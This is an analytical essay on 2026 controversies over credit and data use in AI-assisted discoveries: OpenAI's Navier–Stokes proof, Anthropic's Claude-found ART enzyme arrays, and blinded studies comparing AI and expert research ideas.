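The aim is to make the ripples large while keeping the extra force tiny. Tao (2026) wrote in a shorter post that the existing flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, so they take over at the right time for the next, finer layer. Repeating this without end produces the blowup.

The extra forces may not add up to a smooth force. Suppose a layer has ripples of frequency λ and needs an extra force of size 1/λ². Each differentiation multiplies that size by about λ, so the second derivative has size about 1 and the third about λ. As the layers get finer, the third derivatives grow without limit, and the total force is not smooth. The total can be smooth only if the extra forces shrink faster than every power of 1/λ. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not achieved this for the Euler equations.

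Buckmaster and Alpöge found a variant that did. They proved blowup with a smooth force for three systems: flow through a porous medium, the Boussinesq equations (a model of fluid driven by temperature differences) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. In *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, they start with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. Any fluid that drifts upward is warmer than its new surroundings, so buoyancy pushes it further, and this instability amplifies the layers. Tao thought the variant was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

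Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and says that no language model proposed the programme. OpenAI's paper cites the same line of work. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the proof follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The largest conceptual step behind both results therefore came from people. The AI systems seem to have contributed the narrower idea that had been missing, a way of keeping the force smooth.

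### From rumour to announcement

Most of the dates are undisputed. The dates below come from OpenAI's post and Buckmaster's statement, which *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) and Live Science summarise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba develop the layered method |
| 15 August 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup with a smooth force for Boussinesq and Euler |
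| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that two Millennium problems have fallen and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check, and two calls with Buckmaster follow |
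| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results, with Buckmaster's statement |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |

The rumour misstated what the pair had done. They had solved the Euler equations with a force, which is not a Millennium problem. They believed they also had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but Lean had not finished checking that proof.

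The events of 3 September matter more than either announcement suggests. Buckmaster wrote in an email that day that he and Alpöge were confident in some work and would soon post it. The email, as he quotes it, names neither the problem nor the method, but anyone who knew his research could have guessed that the work concerned fluids. The recipient replied that details would help the two sides avoid competing. OpenAI attributes its shift towards Navier–Stokes to the agents' success with Euler. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others and took 50 hours, that shift also came around 3 September. The timing may well be a coincidence, and time-stamped logs would show whether the email or the shift came first.

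### Two accounts of the same week

| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| What started the effort? | Alpöge had received tips that news of their progress had reached OpenAI | A rumour that the company later connected with the pair |
| How much did people guide the agents? | OpenAI first told him the model had simply received the problem statement, and he then learned that a whole team was involved | Researchers chose problems, moved agents and shared insights between groups |
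| Did the Codex drafts play a part? | He asked about training a second time and got no answer | Nobody accessed specific user data, but an indirect effect through de-identified data is possible, though unlikely |
| What did OpenAI offer? | Release on successive days, or a paper on Navier–Stokes that he would write without Alpöge | A concurrent release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority |
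| How similar are the proofs? | Hardly anyone else was pursuing blowup with a smooth force | The proofs differ significantly |

OpenAI's published description confirms much of what Buckmaster says he learned about human guidance during the calls. The disagreement is over how candid the company was at first. OpenAI concedes priority on the forced Euler result to Buckmaster and Alpöge but claims priority on Navier–Stokes for itself.

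The authorship dispute depends on private conversations. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI's post mentions neither the authorship proposal nor this exchange. Messages or notes from the calls could help settle what people said, but they would reveal little about how the agents found the proof.

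OpenAI said in its post that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer statement from the company, that it is "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. Both statements can be true, because the second covers only Buckmaster's prompts and only a period that includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the collaboration. Outsiders cannot check either statement without OpenAI's data records.

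Buckmaster's statement is more cautious than some coverage of it. He says he has not seen OpenAI's proof, does not know whether the company used his data, and is not accusing anyone.

### Four routes of influence

"Independent" can mean several things here. The pair's work could have influenced OpenAI's proof through training on their private text, through access to it while the agents were running, or through the mere news that someone had solved a famous problem. The two teams' proofs could also resemble each other because both started from the same published papers. Different evidence is needed to assess each possibility.

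A model trained on private drafts could learn a method from them without anyone at OpenAI reading them. De-identification gives little protection against this because it removes names but leaves the mathematics. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. An auditor could check the pair's account settings, then search the training data for distinctive passages from their drafts. The search would have to cover every version of the model used, because OpenAI continued training it and gave the agents a newer version partway through. Training a similar model without data from either account and repeating the run would be a more decisive test. Success would show that the drafts were unnecessary, but failure would be harder to interpret because one run in several might fail anyway. Each run would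 cost millions of dollars.

Access during the run should be easier to trace. The agents could read a cached copy of the internet, but the pair's results did not become public until two days after the agents had finished. Logs of the pages and files that the agents opened would show whether they had seen any private material, and separate records should show whether an employee had opened the pair's Codex sessions. The prompts are just as important, because a researcher who had heard about the method could have included a hint in them. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. If it published them with their dates, other mathematicians could look for advice, such as "add a force" or "build the flow in layers", that had not come from the agents' own work.

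OpenAI acknowledges that news of a solution prompted its effort. Such news is useful even without any mathematics, because people learn from it that a hard problem is worth their time and money. Melanie Matchett Wood made a similar point about the unit distance problem. The rumour may also have contained more than OpenAI reports, such as the fact that the solution was a blowup or used a force. Internal messages from 1 September would show what the researchers had heard. If they assigned many more agents to versions C and D of the problem than to the other two before the Euler result, that would also suggest a hint.

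However, mathematicians were already discussing a blowup in public. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported that recent advances had convinced some prominent researchers that a solution was close. On 3 September, Tao (2026) called a primarily AI-generated solution "increasingly realistic". OpenAI could measure the rumour's effect on the agents by repeating the run with otherwise identical prompts and telling only half of the groups that someone had already succeeded. This would not measure the rumour's effect on the company's decision to spend so much on the agents.

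The best-documented influence on both teams is the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom both cite or credit. Buckmaster called the word "forced" a "bright red flag" because so few people were working on that approach. But versions C and D of the official problem already include a force, and OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions. Agents that searched the literature for blowups with a force could easily have found the layered method, so a general resemblance between the proofs is weak evidence of copying. Specialists would have to look for features that OpenAI's proof shares with the pair's private drafts but not with the earlier papers, such as an unusual choice of layers, a peculiar lemma or a mistake.

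Timing alone isn't strong evidence either. Tao (2026) noted that, "by sheer coincidence", Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had just released an independent result on unforced Euler blowup. They had used a neural network to find a promising candidate but had not yet proved that it works. Clearly, several groups were close to results on these equations at the same time. But their project followed the more common computer-based approach, so it doesn't show that the forced route was obvious.

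On the public evidence, the rumour and the earlier papers both influenced OpenAI's work, and together they are enough to explain it without copying, though they don't rule copying out. The European Mathematical Society also raises the concern that the model is internal to OpenAI. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the run with the same model.

### The results without a force

Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, which avoids the loophole. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a human-readable proof for the unforced Euler equations. Both projects relied heavily on AI and have Lean versions.

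In the new Navier–Stokes proof, the authors used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof does not depend on adding layers under a force. To see why such a flow blows up, suppose each stage is half the size of the last and moves twice as fast, so it takes a quarter of the time. If the first stage lasts one second, all the stages together last 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, while the speed grows without bound.

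Tao describes this as one of the expected paths to the result. It shows that the pair could go beyond their August work, but it does not establish how OpenAI's agents found their approach in September. OpenAI's work could also have influenced the pair's, because OpenAI announced its own unforced Euler result two months before they released theirs. Here, too, shared published ideas could explain much of the similarity, and dated records of the pair's sessions with AI would help separate their contributions from the models'.

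### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Like the earlier Leiden Declaration, it invited further signatures, and it had more than 7,000 a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett quotes him in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* as writing that the situation had deteriorated "markedly".

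The declaration names no company. The medallists object that rushed announcements leave no time to write proofs properly, isolate the new ideas or cite the earlier work behind them. They say this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". Part of this criticism applies to both sides of the Navier–Stokes dispute. OpenAI cited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but it went from rumour to announcement in a week. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who felt forced to publish early, released an Euler paper that Buckmaster called "AI slop". The medallists do not propose a rule for dividing credit in such cases.

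Their main argument is that if companies treat the solution as the goal, a famous problem can be solved without anyone gaining new insight. They say such problems have served as landmarks because solving one usually required new insight, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually taught. June Huh, one of the signatories, told 丁 and 舒 (2026), in *数学界的游戏规则被彻底改变了*, that a correct answer is not the same as understanding, even in mathematics, where people can usually prove an answer correct.

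The medallists do not deny that AI can have ideas, but they write that "AI-conceived ideas" would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians developed them and connected them to the rest of the subject. This is a convincing account of how a field absorbs an idea. It doesn't determine who had the idea first, but it explains why that can be difficult to establish. Also in November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the enormous proof existed only in Lean. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to extract its strategy. Until they have, they can't say which of its ideas are new or which earlier authors deserve credit.

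Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objections "will not age well". He points out that standards of proof have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and an AI's proof may likewise take many mathematicians to interpret. The comparison is fair about the size of a proof, but people wrote the classification over decades and could explain their parts to one another as they went.

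Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his failed attempt, at about age 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. While trying, he noticed that repeatedly taking differences between consecutive terms, starting with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, eventually gives 6, 6, and that other powers behave similarly. Mathematicians already knew the pattern, but Gowers says he learned a lot from the attempt.

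## Anthropic's enzyme finding and the meaning of discovery

The pattern that Gowers noticed at age 11 was already in print, so anyone could check who had found it first. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a dispute began in biology over a finding that may already have been in a research group's unpublished drafts. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented the first result from the company's new molecular biology laboratory. Claude agents had searched a database of genetic sequences and flagged repeated DNA beside an enzyme gene in phages. Anthropic compared the arrangement to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Biologists soon questioned whether the finding was new, whether it was Claude's own, and whether it counted as a discovery.

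### What the agents found

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that bacteria often use such enzymes to defend against viruses. Anthropic's team named the system it found "array-associated reverse transcriptases", or ART. The system has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array, which is a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. MIT Technology Review points out that the enzyme was already known and that Anthropic claimed novelty only for the pattern around it.

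A CRISPR array also consists of short repeats at regular intervals, separated by fragments of DNA from viruses that earlier generations of the bacterium encountered. The cell copies the array into short RNAs, and each RNA guides a protein to matching genetic material, which the protein usually cuts. ART arrays have 3 to 21 copies of their repeat, but none has the *cas* genes that normally accompany a CRISPR array and encode its proteins. The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, says each unit of the array is about 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) long, so a whole array would be roughly 600 to 4,200 nucleotides long.

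Some evidence suggests that the array has a function. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from it. In other researchers' published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus that makes this much RNA from one stretch of DNA probably benefits from it. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Calling the three neighbouring pieces of DNA a "system" is also partly a hypothesis, because it assumes that they work together.

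### An unattended search and a side path

Anthropic's team gave Claude one brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions.

| Stage of the search | Number |
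|---|---|
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Reverse transcriptase clusters recovered | About 200,000 |
| Families of possible partner genes scored | 3,564 |
| Reports filed for people to review | 19 |

Some news stories, such as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), rounded the last two figures to 3,500 candidates and 20 finalists. That makes the work sound like a simple process of elimination, but Constantin reports that ART came from a side investigation. An agent was going through the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed repeats visible "by eye". Before reporting them, it counted them, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers.

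Noticing the repeats is the best evidence that Claude contributed more than processing power. Yoon and colleagues explain that the usual software retrieves relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses any oddity outside those features. Human experts can notice such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. According to Constantin, the brief asked for enzyme systems and did not mention repeats. In Yang and colleagues' terms for discovery, the agent added to the representation of the problem. The addition was modest, since biologists have had programs for finding repeated DNA for decades and already knew from CRISPR that repeats near enzyme genes can matter. The agent had presumably learned this from the literature, as a graduate student would.

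Yoon and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5, the Claude model they used, that respond to repeated DNA. This supports their claim that the model detected the repeats in the sequence it was given. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out their importance for itself, because it could have detected the repeats unaided and still have learned elsewhere that these particular ones were interesting. A fairly easy check would be to plant artificial repeats beside randomly chosen enzymes and count how often the agents flag them and follow them up. If they do so about as often as they would for ART, the model needed no special knowledge of ART to pursue it.

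### How much of the work people did

Anthropic wrote in its post that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In the same post, it described a new way of doing biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". These descriptions are compatible only if "discovered" refers to the search, not the whole project.

Nobody intervened between the brief and the 19 reports. After that, people directed the work, reviewing the reports and running the experiments. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the AI searched the data, screened candidates and organised hypotheses, while human scientists did all the laboratory work. The article also quotes Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, who had reviewed the material. Zhang called the work an exciting example of AI agents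 "contributing" to a biological discovery, a more careful word than Anthropic's, and thought such arrays deserved further study.

Press reports also differed in how they described the AI's role. Reuters used "helped discover" in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), while the summary of Bassi (2026), *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, said the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own".

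Anthropic's wording seems fair for the act of noticing the repeats, and the session transcripts give it better support than most claims of autonomy have. But people chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, partly because many laboratory techniques already rely on these enzymes. People also chose the database, built the software in which the agents ran, and decided that ART was worth announcing. To assess the agents' judgment, a reader would need to know how the other 18 reports held up. If most of them described known systems or errors, the human reviewers did much of the selecting, as Lenat did with AM's concepts.

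### Mestre's unpublished work

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student in computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, challenged the claim. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. 张 (2026), in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, reports that Mestre and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022, had used Claude for research tasks over several years, and had given it unpublished material. Mestre said the overlap included the repeats beside the reverse transcriptase and the molecules associated with them. He could not say whether the unpublished material had influenced Anthropic's result, and he had no proof that the company had used it.

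Anthropic replied that it had not known of any research describing the same finding, and that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations. It also said that Claude's distinctive contribution was recognising that these reverse transcriptases belonged to a larger system.

The denial about training is important, but it covers only one of the possible routes of influence that the Navier–Stokes dispute raised. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report by Tom Howarth in *Science*, notes that a promise not to train on conversations may still allow a company to keep them, review them or analyse them in bulk after removing names. Bulk analysis could reveal which problems attract attention and which seem close to a solution, even if nobody reads a whole manuscript. The risk is greater in a small field, where a few people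 who keep asking about an unusual enzyme stand out. Howarth presents this as a possibility and offers no evidence that it happened here.

A leak may also have been unnecessary. Many researchers were studying reverse transcriptases, so Anthropic didn't need a tip to choose them. The *Staphylococcus* data were public, and Yoon and colleagues describe transcripts in which the agent works from the DNA itself. An agent that read enough sequences could have come across the repeats without help. But Anthropic holds both the transcripts and the records of what went into the model, so an outside auditor would have to inspect them before the question could be settled.

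### Knowing first and publishing first

If Mestre's drafts do describe the same repeats, and no paper did so before September, then Anthropic was the first to publish the finding, but Mestre's group already knew about it. Scientists usually give priority to the first publication because other people can check a published finding and build on it, which they can't do with a draft on a laboratory's server. But this rule only assigns credit and doesn't determine who had the idea first. It also gives a company that can go from search to announcement quickly a large advantage over a doctoral student who wants to understand the system before writing about it.

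An unpublished draft counts as prior art in the broad sense, but patent offices generally consider only what was available to the public. Claude searched the literature before filing its report, and even a perfect search would have missed a private draft. "Previously undescribed" can therefore be true of the published record even if somebody already knew of the finding. If the drafts match and nothing leaked, Claude rediscovered ART, which was new to Claude but not new in Boden's historical sense.

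In the phage case, Penadés and Costa knew their unpublished answer before they put the question to Google's system, so they could compare the two directly. Mestre's material, by contrast, came to light only after the announcement, when nobody had agreed on what would count as a match. A fair comparison would still be possible if Mestre's group gave dated drafts to specialists with no stake in the dispute, who would compare them with the ART report part by part: the enzymes, the partner gene, the repeats, the short RNAs, and the claim that these belong together. If the drafts contained only the repeats, Anthropic's point about the larger system would still hold. If they also grouped all these parts together, little would remain of Anthropic's claim to have had the idea first.

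Mestre's old conversations with Claude might help to date the ideas, but Anthropic, the other party to the dispute, runs the service. Research POP suggests that researchers keep records of their AI use outside the provider's platform, partly so they can show when they developed an idea.

MIT Technology Review reports that people criticised the announcement partly because earlier research existed, an objection to its novelty that does not depend on private drafts. Anthropic's reply about a larger system partly answers this, since a new family can include members that specialists had already found one at a time. Biologists regard such groupings as contributions, and the move from "this phage has odd repeats" to "these phages share an unknown system" is a conceptual one. The grouping was new only if no one had already grouped the same enzymes with their arrays. A specialist's memory of seeing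 something similar is weak evidence unless it leads to a dated paper, dataset or note.

### A pattern without a function

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected on different grounds, arguing in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of the MIT Technology Review article, adds Harrington's suggestion that companies set the bar high now so that people appreciate the achievement when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

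Research on a related enzyme shows what Harrington is asking for. *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, published in *Nature* in 2025, concerns bacterial defence systems that contain reverse transcriptases. These systems make DNA, whereas many other bacterial defences destroy the DNA of an invading virus. In one type, called DRT2, the enzyme uses an RNA template to assemble a new gene, which encodes a protein that fights the virus. The paper explains another type, DRT9, which defends the cell by producing long chains of a single repeated DNA letter. From either account, a biologist can learn what the enzyme makes and what the product is for, and can predict what should happen if someone disables the enzyme, but there is no comparable account of ART yet.

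Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that it did not know what ART does. In answer to the objection, it wrote that many important discoveries began when a scientist noticed something odd, and gave restriction enzymes, the heat-resistant enzyme Taq polymerase and CRISPR as examples.

The examples are true, but they also support Harrington's argument. Japanese researchers described the repeats now called CRISPR in 1987, without knowing what they were for. Several groups noticed in 2005 that the sequences between the repeats matched viruses, and in 2007 an experiment showed that bacteria use them as a defence. The great conceptual step was the idea that a bacterium keeps a genetic record of past infections, which came almost twenty years after the repeats were first described. Taq polymerase has a similar history. Biologists isolated the enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium years before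 Kary Mullis devised PCR, the DNA-copying method that made it famous. In both cases the discoverers deserve credit for the find, but other people had the idea it is remembered for.

Yoon and colleagues claim less at the end of their abstract than the company does in its headline. They conclude that language models can detect anomalies and drive analyses "to initiate biological discoveries", and "initiate" seems about right for ART. MIT Technology Review accepts that reducing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and finds it notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do it, but will not call the result a discovery. It regrets that once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, they debate only "breakthrough or bust". Biologists already have ordinary terms for findings between those extremes, such as "candidate system" or "uncharacterised gene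 family", and either would have caused less trouble.

Only experiments can show whether ART lives up to the comparison with CRISPR. Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic, the few known systems with the same set of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a reason to study ART, and perhaps a good one, but a handful of cases is weak evidence of what another system will do. Biologists would first need to show that the enzyme makes DNA and identify the RNA it copies. They could then disable the enzyme, the partner gene and the array separately and see whether the phage still infects bacteria as well as before. If losing any one of the three had the same effect as losing them all, the case that they form a single system would be much stronger. Anthropic last revised its post on 28 October, and the summary still describes an enzyme system "whose function is still unknown".

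### Scientists who fear being overtaken

Mestre stopped using Claude. 张's article on the dispute describes two other researchers who have set narrower limits. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to look for errors in code. She first replaces variable and parameter names with generic labels so that the code does not reveal the experiment. Samuel Mehr, who studies auditory cognition at the University of Auckland, forbids students to upload protected information to commercial language models and advises them against using the models at any stage of research.

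These precautions protect a laboratory only from its own disclosures. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, warns that even people who opt out of training, or never use these systems, cannot be sure that their information is safe. One reason is that someone else may upload it. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to assess a confidential grant application discloses the applicant's idea, and funders such as the Wellcome Trust have banned the practice.

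The problem is probably not rare. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, describes an OpenAI study of more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists in a programme offering free access to its models. More than two-thirds used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, and over a quarter used it to assess manuscripts. These scientists were already interested in AI, so the shares are likely to be lower among scientists in general. A single snapshot also cannot show whether the autumn's disputes changed anyone's habits. The study shows that a company can sort scientists' messages automatically, without anyone reading them. OpenAI grouped them by task, such as writing or developing ideas, but Howarth's concern is that a company could sort them by scientific subject just as easily.

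Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, thinks secrecy will not solve the larger problem. He expects scientists to find repeatedly that an AI has reached their answer first, even without access to their private data, because the published record contains enough for a capable system to work from. ART is a plausible example, since the sequences were public. If Irving is right, a laboratory that keeps its drafts away from chatbots will avoid one way of losing priority but remain exposed to a more common one, in which somebody able to run 949 agent sessions searches the same published data.

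Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the start-up Adaption, is less convinced that agents can replace the scientists they outperform. Hooker says agents are still poor at posing the questions that drive discovery, and that scientists remain essential for forming hypotheses and choosing directions. The ART search partly fits this view. People chose the enzyme family and asked for new systems, but an agent decided on its own that the repeats were worth a closer look. What the repeats do still has to be worked out in the laboratory.

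## Blinded comparison of research ideas from AI and from experts

Hooker's view that agents are poor at posing questions is a claim about how they compare with scientists. The enzyme search can't test it, because nobody gave a group of biologists the same sequences and asked what they would follow up. A blinded comparison of ideas from people and from an AI includes such a group. In the best-known example, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) reported that experts rated an AI's proposals as more novel than those of other experts. The AI was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

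### How the 2024 study worked

Si and colleagues recruited specialists in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They advertised on Slack, on social media and at a conference. Participants needed at least one paper at a major AI venue. Of the 104 who took part, 49 wrote one proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals; 24 did both, but none reviewed their own. Writers had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals. Reviewers wrote 298 reviews in total and earned $25 for each.

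People and AI systems may prefer different subjects, and judges may like some subjects more than others. All the proposals were therefore about new ways of prompting (instructing) a language model, on one of seven topics such as factuality, coding or bias. Each time a human writer chose a topic, the AI wrote a proposal on it too. All the proposals used the same template: a problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

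A language model then rewrote every proposal in a single style, and the first author checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right 50 per cent of the time. Length may still have been a clue, because the human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI ones 1,186.

For each topic, the AI agent retrieved up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. The reviewers scored three groups of 49 proposals: those written by people, those the agent ranked highest, and those the first author picked from the agent's output. The last two groups had 17 proposals in common.

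### Scores, tests and disagreement

| Average score (1–10) | Human | AI, chosen by the agent | AI, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Several reviews of one proposal are not independent evidence, and some reviewers are harsher than others. Si and colleagues therefore ran three tests, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. The first counted each review separately. The second averaged the reviews of each proposal, which gave mean novelty scores of 4.86 for people's proposals and 5.62 for those the agent chose (p = 0.03). The third used only the 70 reviewers who had scored both kinds, and they rated the AI's proposals 0.94 points higher for novelty on average. The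 AI's advantage in novelty was significant in all three tests. The difference in feasibility was not significant in any of them, so the data do not support summaries that call the AI's ideas less feasible.

The AI proposals had a real but moderate lead on novelty. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen AI proposal would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three.

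Reviewers often disagreed about individual proposals. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed about which proposals belonged in the top or bottom quarter. They agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0 per cent in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9 per cent for ICLR papers on language models. Random disagreement mostly averages out over 49 proposals, but a preference shared by most reviewers does not. If most reviewers were impressed by unfamiliar phrasing, adding more of them would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

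That is a real possibility here. Later material from the project includes AI titles such as "Empathetic Cascading Networks" and "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation". Reviewers found some AI proposals too vague to carry out, and human ones better grounded but often incremental. In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to earlier papers to argue that a method was not new, though finding copied ideas reliably takes a proper search. The proposals were also mainly methods, so most of the novelty being judged was methodological in Foster's terms, and the study provides little evidence about new concepts or questions.

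### The best of many against a single entry

The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though its prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and included an instruction not to repeat them. The proportion of new ideas fell with every batch, so generating more would have added little.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the study as a comparison of two processes for generating and selecting ideas, because the AI sampled extensively while each person contributed a single idea. That idea was usually not the person's best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43 per cent of those they had worked on, close to the middle.

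A rough calculation suggests that selection alone could have produced the AI's lead. Suppose that people and the AI have equally novel ideas on average, and that novelty follows a normal curve. The agent submitted about 7 proposals per topic out of 200. If it had picked the 7 most novel without error, they would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. The actual lead was about 0.57 standard deviations, which a ranking that correlated with the reviewers' novelty scores at only 0.26 would produce (0.26 × 2.2 ≈ 0.57). This doesn't show that selection did produce the lead, and the agent's ranker was built to predict acceptance rather than novelty. But it beat chance at predicting acceptance, picking the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4 per cent of the time in a test on past ICLR submissions.

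Such selection is unfair if the question is whether the AI's typical idea is more original than a researcher's, but a laboratory that needs proposals won't care how many the system discarded. In the third group, the first author chose the ideas, and the overall score was half a point higher than when the agent chose. Part of the credit for that group therefore belongs to the first author, just as part of the credit for the AI Scientist's workshop papers belongs to the people who picked them.

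Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, instead set up a comparison that deliberately favored the human ideas, as a check on their labels. They took the human ideas from accepted papers whose ratings put them in the top tenth of their area at ICLR, and whose originality no reviewer had disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated each AI idea in one attempt, without access to the literature. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs blind, preferred the human idea in all 30, and judged none of the AI ideas novel. The study used only one judge. Taken with the 2024 result, it is hard to read either score as a measure of AI ideas in general.

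### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The reviewers in 2024 had only proposals to go on. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers turn 19 of the human proposals and 24 of the AI ones into finished projects. Each researcher named some preferred topics and then received a random proposal from one of them, with no indication of its source. They could change details of the experiment but not the method. They worked for 103 hours on average and handed in their code and a short paper, and 58 reviewers, again blind to the source, wrote 181 reviews. (The panel was not entirely fresh, since the acknowledgements name more than a dozen people who had also reviewed in 2024.)

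| Average score (1–10) | Human, proposal | Human, finished | AI, proposal | AI, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but none of those final differences is significant when each project is counted once. The human lead becomes significant only if every review is treated as independent evidence, and even then not for novelty. So the AI ideas lost their advantage, but the study didn't establish that the human ideas were better.

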